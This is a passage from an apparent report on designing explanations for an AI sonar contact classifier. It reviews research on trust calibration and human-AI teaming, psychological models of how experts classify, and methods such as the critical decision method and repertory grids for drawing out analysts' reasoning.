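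Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and the classifier's actual performance. They used six measures of performance, including overall accuracy and accuracy on the cases the participant saw. The group with the warning differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The researchers described these differences as inconsistent and found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

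The particular set of 15 images explained, on average, about 31 per cent of the variation in how well calibrated participants' trust was, while the introductory information added about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. However, some of the 31 per cent probably comes from how calibration was calculated. If everyone rated every prediction 70, their average distance from the truth would be zero for a set with 70 per cent accuracy and 10 points for a set with 80 per cent accuracy, even though nobody had noticed a difference. The image set explained only 6.4 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is better evidence of what people noticed.

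Two features of the design also limit what the study can show about operators. Participants rated predictions but did not accept or reject them, so the study does not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. They were also not dermatologists. They had seen a short introduction to the signs of skin cancer, and most could not have known whether a saliency map had highlighted the right part of a lesion. Participants never learned which predictions were correct, so they had little opportunity to improve with experience. Sonar crews have the same problem at sea, so the lack of learning is relevant to them.

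General disclaimers may do even less to calibrate trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports 378 ratings of advisory paragraphs with different disclaimers about AI. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and participants generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw. Those ratings alone don't show that the trust was misplaced, but a warning that applies equally to every case gives readers no reason to doubt one case more than another.

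### A classifier that asks for help

A warning about the individual case seems to work better, at least on a simple task. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an image classifier, both with 80 per cent accuracy. One version used the highest probability it gave to any class as its confidence. The other had a second neural network, trained to output 1 when the classifier's label was correct and 0 when it was wrong. This second network gave low scores to most wrong labels and high scores to most right ones, whereas the ordinary probabilities for right and wrong labels overlapped a great deal.

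When the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold, the screen displayed a request for help. Participants had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves. They saw the classifier's label and confidence only after the team had submitted its answer. The threshold began at 50 per cent and moved by five points when a participant ignored a request or took over without one.

Eight people took part in the first round, each completing 50 images with each version. An accuracy of 80 per cent means about 40 right labels and 10 wrong ones in each session.

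| Average per session, first round | Ordinary probability | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels that people replaced | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Wrong labels that people let stand | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Both kinds of error fell by at least half, which a general rise or fall in acceptance could not achieve. Reported trust was also about 34 per cent higher with learned self-assessment. Eight more people took part in a second round, in which a neural network replaced the threshold and decided when to ask for help. The pattern was similar, and trust was about 52 per cent higher. The two classifiers were equally accurate, so their labels deserved equal trust. But participants were rating their whole experience, and a system that asks for help at the right time is more dependable to work with.

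The experiment shows that people can adjust their reliance case by case when the signal is good and takes a second to read. It is much weaker evidence about difficult classifications, because the images were clear pictures of familiar things such as cats, ships and aeroplanes, which participants could probably have labelled almost perfectly by themselves. Nearly all of the team's errors were wrong labels that people let stand. In the example of the 100 contacts, using such easy images would be like raising the operator's accuracy from 60 per cent to nearly 100. A contact that is hard for the classifier may be just as hard for the sonar analyst asked to help.

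All 16 participants were also engineers and scientists with AI experience at the company that ran the study. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge this and the simplicity of the task. They add that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment, especially for a complex system in a new situation. A submarine's classifier may most need help in those conditions.

### When people and AI work together

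Warmsley and colleagues compared two versions of a team, but a navy also needs to know whether the team outperforms the classifier or the analyst alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They distinguish augmentation, in which the combination outperforms the person alone, from synergy, in which it outperforms both the person and the AI alone.

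In the 100-contact example, the team without an explanation achieves synergy by a small margin, since its 82 correct classifications exceed the classifier's 80 and the operator's 60. (This assumes that the operator would be right 60 per cent of the time on all 100.) Most real teams have done worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found no synergy on average across 370 comparisons. The same research group's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), gives results for both periods:

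| Average effect (g) | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The unit, g, is the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of scores, so 0.5 is a moderate effect. The update draws on 1,955 comparisons for the first row but only 171 for the second, because few experiments also measured the AI alone. AI assistance helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Comparing assisted operators only with unassisted ones will not reveal this loss.

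Results also vary widely around the averages. *AutoAnalysis* attributes about 93 per cent of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance, so some combinations may well have achieved synergy. MIT Sloan (2024), the 2024 authors' institution, reports that combinations often fell short on decision-making tasks and were more promising on creative ones. Classifying a vessel is a decision-making task. It also reports that combinations were most likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI alone, probably because people who know more about a task are better at recognising the AI's mistakes and do better when they overrule it. This gives some hope for combining expert sonar analysts with a classifier, provided the analysts outperform it.

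These averages combine systems that explained their outputs with systems that did not, so they don't measure how much the explanations contributed. Ventura and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations can increase trust without reliably improving decisions. They also cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the advice. A sonar analyst could likewise enter a classification before the display shows the classifier's label. This would preserve the analyst's independent judgement but lose most of the time the classifier was supposed to save, so crews could probably use it only for the most dangerous contacts.

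### Reasons or a confidence figure

If a short request for help can improve decisions, a designer might reasonably leave out the reasons and concentrate on producing a good confidence figure. To decide whether to accept a label, the operator must compare the probability that the label is right with the probability that they would be right without it. In the 100-contact example, the operator should accept any label with more than a 60 per cent chance of being right and reclassify the rest. A well-calibrated confidence figure gives the first probability directly. Ventura and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues, who argue that people also need help with the second because they can misjudge their own accuracy.

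Confidence figures also have practical advantages. The operator can read one at a glance, and engineers can test the figures before the submarine sails by checking that about 80 per cent of the labels marked "80 per cent" are correct. A number is also less likely than a well-written reason to make a wrong label sound convincing. People seem able to use reliability information in this form. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the brightness of each source on a display showed how reliable it was, and participants gave the more reliable sources more weight.

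Explanations are useful because the operator can have information that the classifier lacks. Suppose that ten of the 100 contacts are close to a louder ship. The classifier does not account for masking, so it labels each of the ten with 78 per cent confidence but gets only three right. An operator who relies on the confidence figure accepts all ten labels, and the team also gets three right. If an explanation shows that the labels depend on the absence of trawl noise, an operator who knows about the louder ship has grounds to reject them. At the usual 60 per cent accuracy, the operator would then get six right. The real figure would probably be lower because the noise hampers the operator too, but anything above three would be an improvement.

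The designers could reduce this advantage by training the classifier to account for masking. Its confidence would then fall near louder ships, and the operator would need the explanation less. Explanations are therefore most valuable where the designers did not anticipate the problem and the operator can recognise it, which is also where confidence figures are least dependable. But an explanation helps only if the operator looks at it even when confidence is high, and few operators will do so for every contact.

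An experiment that compares an explanation with a bare label cannot separate the explanation's benefit from any benefit that a confidence figure alone could have provided. In a fairer test, every participant would see the classifier's well-calibrated confidence, but only half would also see its reasons. Researchers would then count how many right and wrong labels each group accepts. The test would need to include some cases in which the classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence and the participants have information that it lacks.

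## How experts classify

An explanation in experts' terms assumes that experts classify for reasons they can put into words. Psychologists have several accounts of how people classify, and each one implies a different kind of reason.

### Definitions, typical cases and remembered cases

The oldest account defines a class by a set of conditions that all its members meet and nothing else does. The reason for a label is then that the object meets those conditions. Early experiments in cognitive psychology used such classes, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on categorization. Participants had to discover a rule such as "all red triangles", and researchers measured how quickly they did so. Vessels are harder to define by sound. Trawl noise is almost sufficient to establish that a vessel is trawling. It isn't necessary, because the listener may not hear it, but the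 command team in the Karen accident treated it as if it were.

Many everyday classes have no workable definition. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that no set of conditions covers everything people call a game. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people compare an object with a prototype, the properties that members of a class typically have. Most people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and they classify typical members faster. In a 1968 experiment by Posner and Keele, participants learned to sort dot patterns that were distortions of originals they had not seen. They later classified the originals better than new distortions, as if they had averaged the patterns from training. On this account, an analyst calls a contact a merchant vessel because it sounds like a typical one.

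People also remember particular cases, which psychologists call exemplars. They tend to recognise the examples they learned from better than the prototype, even though those examples are less typical. If they stored only the prototype, they should recognise it better. On the exemplar account, an analyst calls a contact a merchant vessel because it sounds more like particular merchant vessels they remember than like remembered trawlers.

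An operator would challenge these reasons in different ways. If the reason is a rule, the operator can check whether the feature is present and whether the rule has exceptions. If it is a typical case, the operator can ask whether the class has a typical case at all. "Fishing vessel" covers both a small wooden trawler and a factory ship, and the average of the two may sound like neither. If the reason is a set of remembered cases, the operator can ask whether they were recorded in similar conditions, since a trawler recorded in quiet water is a poor guide to one beside a cargo ship.

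Knowledge of causes also affects classification. People link wings to flight, so they treat wings as more important to being a bird than other features birds share. An analyst who knows that a heavy net slows a boat could suspect trawling when a vessel hardly moves although its shaft is turning quickly, even without remembering a similar contact.

### Classification by similarity

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky turned the exemplar account into a mathematical model, the generalized context model. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* sets out its equations beside those of a prototype model. The first step is to measure the distance between the new object i and each remembered case j:

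d(i, j) = Σ w × |difference between i and j on a feature|

The sum runs over all the features. Each feature has an attention weight w between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Distance then becomes similarity:

s(i, j) = exp(−c × d(i, j))

An identical case has a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards zero as distance grows. The constant c is sensitivity, which determines how quickly it falls. The probability of a class is its share of the total similarity:

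P(class) = sum of similarities to cases in that class ÷ sum of similarities to all cases

Suppose an analyst scores vessels from 0 to 1 on two features, how much the propeller's speed varies and how loud the vessel is. The analyst remembers two fishing vessels and two merchant ships, and c is 4. An unknown contact scores 0.6 for variation and 0.4 for loudness. With equal weights, its distance from the first fishing vessel in the table is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the similarity is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. The last three columns show the similarities under different attention weights, listed with the weight for variation first. All the numbers are invented.

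| Remembered case | Variation, loudness | Weights 0.5, 0.5 | Weights 0.9, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing vessel A | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fishing vessel B | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Merchant ship A | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Merchant ship B | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| **Probability of fishing vessel** | | **0.60** | **0.70** | **0.47** |

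For an analyst who weights all features equally, the fishing vessels account for 1.22 of a total similarity of 2.04, or about 0.60. For one who attends mainly to the propeller, their share is about 0.70. One who attends mainly to loudness would call the contact a merchant ship, because it is exactly as loud as merchant ship A. Loudness is a poor guide because it depends on both distance and the vessel. The three analysts have the same memories and hear the same sound, and differ only in what they attend to.

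### Expertise as learned attention

In this model, people can become better at classifying by learning which features to attend to. Nosofsky tested the role of attention in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*. He recorded how often people confused 16 stimuli when identifying them individually, and used these errors to work out how similar people found the stimuli. The model accurately predicted how people sorted the same stimuli in four classification tasks, but only when he assumed that attention changed the similarities to suit each task. How alike two sounds seem can therefore depend on the task. Kruschke built a network called ALCOVE that learns from experience how much attention to give each feature and how strongly each remembered case counts towards a class.

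ALCOVE starts with a given set of features, but people often have to learn the features too. A child may first see the letter M as an arrangement of lines and later as a single shape. Adults trained to classify patterns of line segments also began to see the most useful combinations as wholes. One trainee analyst may therefore make mistakes because they attend to loudness, and another because they can't hear changes in the propeller's speed. A display that lists "propeller speed varies" would help the first trainee immediately, but the second would need practice with recordings.

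An expert may also perceive finer differences than a novice, which the model represents as a higher value of c. With equal weights, raising c from 4 to 12 in the example increases the probability of a fishing vessel from 0.60 to 0.77. More attention to the propeller and sharper hearing can produce similar improvements, so an analyst's accuracy alone is not enough to determine which of them training has changed.

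The model also matters for displays that list features and weights. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* points out that similarities on separate features multiply, so two items are very similar only if they match on every feature that matters. Merchant ship A matches the contact's loudness perfectly, but its similarity is only 0.24 when most attention is on the propeller.

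A prototype model is easier to present as a list. The average fishing vessel in the example scores 0.6 and 0.35, and the average merchant ship 0.25 and 0.5. With equal weights and the same c, comparing the contact with these averages gives odds of about 2.2 to 1 in favour of a fishing vessel. These odds are exactly the product of one factor for the propeller (about 2.0) and one for loudness (about 1.1), so a list could show the whole calculation. With several remembered cases in each class, the odds generally can't be separated this way, because the effect of one feature depends on how well each case matches on the others. A list can then only approximate the reasoning, and showing archived recordings, each with its similarity to the contact, would describe it more accurately.

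### Recognition under time pressure

In these experiments, participants sort simple items into a few classes that the researcher has chosen, whereas experts at work have to understand a changing situation and act on it. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters, who averaged 23 years' service, about difficult fires they had commanded. Each commander described a fire from beginning to end. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and asked about the options and reasons at each point where the commander could have acted differently.

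Commanders showed signs of comparing two or more options side by side at fewer than 12 per cent of the 156 decision points. At over 80 per cent, they recognised the situation as typical of a familiar kind and took the action that usually went with it. The interviewers had first asked about rules, calculations and comparisons, and turned to other descriptions only when the commanders could offer none of these. That order should have favoured the opposite result, which makes the finding more convincing.

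This evidence still depends on what people remembered of their own thinking. Klein and colleagues describe such reports as indirect evidence with its own biases. The commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing between options, so the researchers had to infer most of the alternatives. The percentages also don't measure whether the commanders decided correctly, only how they decided, and a quick decision from experience can be wrong.

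The researchers developed the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. Its most important claim, according to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Gary Klein's website, is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first. Tissington (2004), in *Command decisions*, says that recognising a situation brings expectations, plausible goals, relevant cues and typical actions. An analyst who recognises a merchant ship on passage would expect it to hold its course, aim to keep track of it, listen for a steady propeller and consider it safe to pass beneath. People may then imagine how the action will turn out. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) describes this as a fast simulation, after which the person proceeds, changes the action, reassesses the situation or tries the next option.

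If analysts notice the relevant cues as part of recognising a contact, they may not have reached the label by adding those cues up. An analyst who is asked why a contact is a merchant ship might mention the steady propeller because recognising the ship drew their attention to it. The answer could describe the sound correctly and still be wrong about how the analyst reached the label.

In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2021) found a similar pattern in slower work. They asked six defence intelligence analysts each to describe one memorable task. The analysts picked up on cues, formed expectations and looked for changes from what was normal. One compared the job to a family doctor's, deciding whether something is different enough to investigate. This takes long familiarity with ordinary cases, which analysts gain partly by reading routine reports.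 The researchers want AI to support expertise without hindering its development. A submarine analyst who lets a classifier handle every routine contact will have fewer remembered cases to compare with an unusual one.

### Fitting data to a frame

Recognition can fail, or produce an answer that later evidence contradicts. The data/frame account describes what people do then. A frame is an explanatory structure that accounts for the data and guides the search for more, according to *Data-Frame Theory* on Gary Klein's website. "Merchant ship on passage" is a frame in this sense, since it explains a steady beat and suggests what to listen for next. (The next section deals with the frames that sonar analysts themselves use.)

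Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, divide the process into six activities. They are illustrated here with an invented contact that an analyst first takes for a merchant ship:

- **Elaborating the frame:** the analyst counts the propeller blades to work out what kind of merchant ship it is.
- **Questioning it:** the contact turns for the third time, which a ship on passage would rarely do.
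- **Preserving it:** the analyst explains the turns as an attempt to avoid other traffic.
- **Comparing frames:** the analyst considers a trawler as well and looks for evidence that would separate the two.
- **Seeking a frame:** neither explanation fits well, so the analyst looks for another.
- **Reframing:** the analyst decides that the contact is a trawler and that another ship is masking its gear.

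The frame affects what counts as evidence. For example, not hearing the gear means little to an analyst who suspects masking. Keeping a frame is often sensible, since ships do turn to avoid traffic and sonar data contain many oddities. It becomes dangerous when analysts explain away each new oddity separately, as with the lost hull tile in the Karen accident.

Sieck and colleagues studied how experts and novices make sense of surprises by asking six experienced and six novice US Army information-operations officers to read fictional reports from peacekeeping in Bosnia. Each scenario had 11 to 17 reports, with several storylines and some irrelevant messages. In one, a neglected sewage problem led to a cholera outbreak in a refugee camp, and the disease spread when refugees moved to another camp. The officers read the reports one at a time and commented on each, and the researchers classified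 their inferences and explanations.

Experts and novices both looked for connections between the reports, even the irrelevant ones. The experts drew on more knowledge and had more to say, so most finished only one scenario in two hours, while novices could finish two. The comparison is therefore uneven, with the cholera scenario making up four of the seven expert sessions but only four of the ten novice sessions. Some differences between the groups could come from the scenarios rather than from expertise.

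Across three years of such studies, experts were much more likely than others to ask good questions about evidence that did not fit. They also tended to understand the situation before planning their actions, whereas the fire commanders thought of an action as soon as they recognized a fire. The difference may be due to time, since fire commanders often had only seconds to decide. A sonar analyst probably works more like a fire commander at first, and more like an information-operations officer if the contact later behaves strangely.

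Sieck and colleagues also concluded that most experts lack a complete mental model of a complex situation. Experts instead rely on fragments such as local links between cause and effect, rules of thumb and patterns of cues. An analyst may know that a net slows a boat and that a certain rhythm in the sound usually means a four-bladed propeller, without having a general theory of ship noise. A display that presents expert reasoning as one connected argument could make that reasoning seem more complete than it is.

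### What experts notice and how finely they classify

Experts also use finer categories than novices do. Most people find it easier to recognise something as a dog than as an animal or a terrier, so psychologists call "dog" the basic level of classification. This level depends on how much a person knows about the subject. In a 1991 study by Tanaka and Taylor, bird experts identified a bird's species as easily as they identified it as a bird. If sonar analysts develop in the same way, an experienced one may recognise a stern trawler as readily as a trainee recognises a fishing vessel.

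A display would then need to match the level of detail in its reasons to the reader's expertise. An expert might learn nothing from "Fishing vessel, because there is trawl noise", while the features that separate one kind of trawler from another could mean little to a trainee. Some decisions, though, call for a coarser classification than an expert could make. A submarine crew deciding whether to pass beneath a contact mainly needs to know whether it has gear in the water.

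Training also changes which differences people hear. English speakers distinguish "b" from "p" partly by how long after the release of air the vocal cords start to vibrate. When researchers lengthen this delay in small, equal steps, listeners report a sudden change from one consonant to the other, and they find it harder to tell apart two sounds on the same side of the boundary than two on opposite sides. People hear the differences as more gradual when they don't have to choose between two labels, so an analyst who must answer "trawler" or "merchant" may report a clearer difference than one who can place the sound on a scale.

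Context can also change what people hear. A sound halfway between "s" and "sh" sounds like "s" at the end of "malpractice" and like "sh" at the end of "abolish". Hearing a colour word such as "blue" also affects how accurately people tell colours apart just afterwards. If labels influence sonar analysts in the same way, an analyst who reads "merchant vessel, regular beat" before listening may hear an ambiguous beat as more regular than it is. Listening would still be useful, but it would not be an independent check. This is another reason for analysts to commit to an answer before they see the label.

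Poor conditions can limit even good listeners. *Performance during a Task That Simulates Passive Sonar Operator Duties* (Peltier, Guillory and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a simulated sonar display that novices could learn quickly. Participants watched for signals of different strengths and sorted them into classes. They made more errors when signals were numerous and at their weakest. The experiment did not compare novices with experts, so it cannot show how much experience reduces these errors. Learned attention should help analysts ignore distracting features, but they still cannot hear a sound that another ship has drowned out.

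### More than one kind of reasoning

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on concepts, most psychologists now accept that people classify things using prototypes, exemplars and causal theories, which psychologists once treated as rival explanations. They also accept that the same person may use different ones on different occasions, even for the same subject. A sonar analyst could recognise a ferry by its likeness to one heard yesterday, apply a rule about trawl noise to the next contact and use knowledge of engines to classify a third.

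Nosofsky and Johansen argue for a simpler view. They show that an exemplar model can reproduce many results that other researchers had attributed to separate systems for rules and prototypes, because attention and sensitivity change with the context. In the earlier example, if all the attention goes to the propeller and c rises to 20, the probability that the contact is a fishing vessel becomes 0.99. The model then behaves almost exactly as if it used the rule "call it a fishing vessel if variation exceeds about 0.4", although it contains no rule and still compares the contact with four remembered ships. Someone who saw only the analyst's labels could not tell whether the analyst was applying that rule or comparing the contact with remembered ships.

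This disagreement matters less for designing a display than for psychology, because either way there may be no single line of expert reasoning for an explanation to match. If analysts use several processes, a designer who copies the reasoning behind one decision may misdescribe the next, and even a single process relies on different features for different tasks. A classifier may also use features that no analyst would consider.

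Experts may use the same terms even when they reason in different ways. "The propeller's speed varies" could be the condition in a rule, part of what makes a trawler typical, or a way a new contact resembles an old one. A designer can therefore borrow the experts' terms without claiming that the classifier reasons like an analyst, and can fit the explanation to how the classifier works. A program that applies a threshold could show the threshold, and one that compares recordings could play the closest matches. Borrowing terms will work less well for patterns that experts hear as a whole, because an analyst may recognise such a pattern instantly but have no words for its parts.

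## Drawing out experts' reasoning

Sonar analysts rarely have to spell out what they listen for, so a designer who wants to explain a classifier in their terms must first learn those terms. A general question such as "How do you recognise a trawler?" tends to get an answer repeated from the training manual. Interviewers learn more by giving the analyst something specific to work on, such as a difficult case to retell or several recordings to compare.

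### Preparing the ground

*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) advises researchers to read the field's manuals and technical reports before they interview anyone. When Hoffman studied people who interpret aerial photographs, he learned the basic definitions first, because asking experts what limestone is would have wasted their time. For sonar, the reading could include *Research on Factors Influencing the Interpretation of Sonar Signals* (Mackie, 1974), a report for the US Navy that covers clue recognition, memory aids and how well submarine sonar operators classify targets.

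Documents leave out much of what experts do. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting the visible floors of a tall building towards the city centre. If she could not see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., she expected pilots to stay on the ground until after lunch. The rule worked for her, but no official procedure would contain it.

The researcher also has to decide who counts as an expert. Hoffman reserves the word for people whose judgements are unusually accurate and who can handle rare or difficult cases. He recommends using more than one kind of evidence, such as career history, measured performance and ratings by colleagues. Measured performance is especially important in sonar, because analysts may spend years at sea without learning which of their classifications were wrong. Researchers can test analysts on archived recordings of known vessels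 before building a display around their vocabulary.

### Retelling a difficult case

The critical decision method grew out of Klein and colleagues' interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer asks for one difficult case and goes through it several times, looking for more detail on each pass. In Hoffman's short version, the expert tells the story, the interviewer turns it into a timeline, the expert corrects the timeline, and the interviewer asks about each entry. The full method usually adds "what if" questions. The table shows how this might work in an invented case where an analyst first mistook a trawler for a merchant ship.

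| Pass | What the interviewer asks for | What the analyst might add |
|---|---|---|
| Story | What happened, from beginning to end | The crew called the contact a merchant ship and changed the label 20 minutes later |
| Timeline | Times, corrections and missing events | A ferry crossed the same bearing just before the crew chose the label |
| Probes | What information the analyst used, and how the case compared with typical ones | The beat sounded rough once the ferry had gone |
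| What if | What would have changed the decision | Without the ferry, the analyst would have suspected a trawler immediately |

The analyst's first account leaves out the ferry, the main reason for the mistake. A designer who heard only that account might build a display that shows the beat but gives no warning when another ship is masking it.

Hoffman also describes the knowledge audit, a set of questions about what experience has taught the expert. One is about times when the data or equipment pointed one way and the expert's judgement another. In sonar, the answers could show when an operator should overrule a classifier. Another is about what the expert noticed that others missed.

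In *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024) combined both techniques to study MACHINA, a system that schedules telescopes to track objects in orbit. They interviewed eight people who were testing the system or might later use it, and whose listed experience ranged from nine months to 40 years. Each session lasted an hour, with one researcher asking most of the questions and two taking notes. They asked first about times when people had improvised outside normal operations, then about working with an AI system.

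One site did not allow recording, so the researchers relied on handwritten notes there. Notes can preserve the main events of a story but easily lose the speaker's exact words. That would be a serious loss for an explanation in experts' terms, which depends on whether the analyst said "rough", "uneven" or "irregular". Submarine crews are likely to work under similar restrictions.

Fitzgerald and colleagues introduced MACHINA before they asked about past decisions. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) likewise places a description of the planned system before the questions about critical decisions. This order helps people say what they would want from the system, but it is less suitable for collecting constructs, because an analyst who has just heard about a classifier may mention only features that a computer seems likely to detect.

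For a project of six to twelve months, *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020) suggests turning interview transcripts into a design by first sorting the material into themes and making a table of the difficult decisions and what each one requires. Designers then work with users on sketches and test mock-ups before anyone builds the software.

The critical decision method is good at capturing the circumstances of a decision, such as what else was happening, what the expert expected, and which information was missing. It is weaker on ordinary cases, because people choose memorable ones. Knowing the outcome also changes what people remember, so an analyst who now knows that the contact was a trawler may remember the rough beat as clearer than it was. When two analysts describe different incidents, the researcher has no common set of sounds on which to compare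 their judgements.

### Thinking aloud

A think-aloud protocol records what people say while they do a task, so they do not have to remember their reasoning afterward. The researcher plays a recording, asks the analyst to classify it and say whatever comes to mind, and says only "keep talking" if the analyst falls silent. The researcher then transcribes the speech, divides it into short segments and assigns each to a category, such as noticing a feature, guessing a class or checking a guess. A second person usually categorizes some of the same segments to see whether the categories are clear.

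An analyst might say, "Steady... no, it dipped... something on top of it... try lower down." These fragments show what the analyst noticed and in what order, including a first impression soon dropped. The analyst would probably leave that impression out when retelling the analysis a month later.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, the psychologists who did most to establish the method, distinguished between voicing thoughts and explaining them. Fox, Ericsson and Best's 2011 analysis of 94 studies found that simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed, although it tended to slow them down. When researchers asked people to describe or explain what they were doing, performance improved, so the request had changed the thinking the researchers wanted to record. The expert commentary on underwater vehicles that Chiyah Garcia and colleagues collected was an explanation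 of this kind. It was a good source of wording for users, but weaker evidence of how the expert normally reasoned.

Thinking aloud is awkward for sonar analysts because they have to talk while listening. They also have little time to talk. Aaron Amick puts the time for classifying a contact at 30 to 45 seconds, which allows roughly 75 to 110 words at an ordinary speaking rate. Researchers can pause the recording, but this gives the analyst longer to think than at sea. Recognition is the hardest part to capture, because an analyst who recognizes a ferry at once may say only "ferry".

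### Comparing cases in threes

The repertory grid is designed to draw out more than such one-word answers. George Kelly, an American clinical psychologist, introduced it in 1955 as part of his theory of personal constructs. He thought people behaved somewhat like scientists, forming expectations about the world and revising them from experience. He called the distinctions they used to do this constructs, and he wanted to find out which ones a particular patient used to understand other people.

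Kelly's constructs have two ends because the meaning of a word depends on its opposite. An analyst who calls a sound "steady" may mean that the propeller's speed does not vary (the opposite of "fluctuating") or that the sound never drops out (the opposite of "intermittent"). An operator who saw only "steady" on a display would have to guess which was meant.

To build a grid, a researcher chooses a set of recordings and plays three of them. The analyst says which two are alike and how the third differs. Suppose the analyst pairs two recordings because both have an irregular beat, while the third has a regular one. "Regular to irregular beat" becomes a construct, and the analyst rates every recording on it, often from 1 to 5. The researcher repeats the process with other groups of three until no new constructs appear.

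Seven to ten comparisons are usually enough. Eight recordings can form 56 different groups of three, so the researcher has to choose which groups to use, and that choice affects the result. If every recording comes from quiet water, the analyst has no reason to mention masking. If the recordings are poor, the analyst may group them by hiss or hum from the equipment. The researcher therefore has to include the conditions in which the display will be used at sea. When the analyst uses a vague word, the researcher also has to ask what it means before accepting it as a construct.

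A grid covers more cases than a retold incident and makes people's answers easier to compare, since everyone can rate the same sounds. But it reveals little about the order in which analysts notice features, what they expect next, or how their decisions change when they have no time to listen again.

### A grid of four recordings

Suppose an analyst has compared recordings of two trawlers and two merchant ships and produced three constructs. A rating of 1 means the sound is at the construct's first-named end, and 5 means it is at the other end. The ratings are invented.

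| Construct | Trawler A | Trawler B | Merchant ship A | Merchant ship B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular to irregular beat | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Muffled to bright | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Slow to fast rhythm | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The beat separates the classes well. The trawlers average 4.5 and the merchant ships 1.5, and a dividing line at 3 classifies all four ships correctly. Brightness separates them much less well, with averages of 3.5 and 2.5. Trawler A and merchant ship A both score 3 for brightness, so no dividing line can separate them.

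Cluster analysis groups constructs that the analyst used in similar ways. The calculation begins by adding up the differences between two rows, ignoring whether each is positive or negative. If D is that total and n is the number of recordings, a common score for a five-point scale is:

match = 100 − (200 × D) ÷ (4 × n)

With four recordings, the match is 100 − 12.5D. Beat and brightness differ by 1, 1, 2 and 0, so D is 4 and the match is 50 per cent. Beat and rhythm, as rated, have a D of 12 and a match of −50 per cent. But the direction of a construct is arbitrary, so the program also reverses each one by subtracting every rating from 6. Rhythm then runs from fast to slow, and its ratings become 4, 5, 1 and 2, the same as those for beat, so the match is 100 per cent. The program joins beat and rhythm first, and brightness joins them later at 50 per cent.

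For these recordings, then, "irregular beat" and "slow rhythm" are the same construct with its ends reversed. A display that listed both would seem to give two reasons for suspecting a trawler when the grid supports only one. Suppose trawlers are four times as likely as merchant ships to produce an irregular beat, and also four times as likely to produce a slow rhythm. An operator who started from even odds and treated the two as independent would multiply the ratios and get odds of 16 to 1. If the two always occur together, the correct odds are 4 to 1.

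The recordings can't show whether irregular and slow always go together. A ship's propeller can turn slowly and evenly, and one recording of such a ship would separate the two constructs. Two unrelated constructs can also match by chance. If an analyst ranked four recordings at random on each, without ties, the rankings would be identical or exactly reversed one time in 12. Ten unrelated constructs make 45 pairs, so almost four pairs would match by chance on average. With eight recordings, the chance for each pair falls to about one in 20,000.

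The same caution applies when a construct appears to separate the classes. A random ranking of two trawlers and two merchant ships puts both trawlers at the same end one time in three. With five of each, all five trawlers end up together at one end one time in 126. A designer should therefore test a promising construct on new recordings before adding it to the display.

The sonar analyst can help interpret the clusters. *The Qualitative Analysis of Repertory Grid Data* proposes a method in which the participant leads the interpretation by exploring how constructs cluster around an issue that matters to them. An analyst who saw beat and rhythm grouped together might explain that a heavy net produces both, or object that they are quite different and name a vessel that shows the difference.

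Combining the grids of several analysts is harder, because each chose their own words. Rojon, McDowall and Saunders, in *A Novel Use of Honey's Aggregation Approach*, examine a way of generating constructs for a whole group. In Honey's approach, everyone also rates the cases on one construct that the researcher supplies, and the researcher notes how closely each personal construct matches it. Suppose the supplied construct runs from trawler to merchant ship, and an analyst rates the four cases 1, 1, 5 and 5. Rhythm matches it at 75 per cent, as does beat when reversed, while brightness matches at most 25 per cent in either direction. The researcher can then group constructs with similar meanings across analysts while keeping track of how relevant each was to the person who produced it.

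These percentages look more exact than the judgements behind them. One analyst's 4 may be another's 3, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Yorke (1983), in *The repertory grid*, rejects Kelly's claim that the theory of personal constructs is scientific and places it among the interpretive human sciences. On that view, the arithmetic does not determine what a cluster means, but the researcher can ask the analyst about it.

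### Sonar analysts and sound engineers

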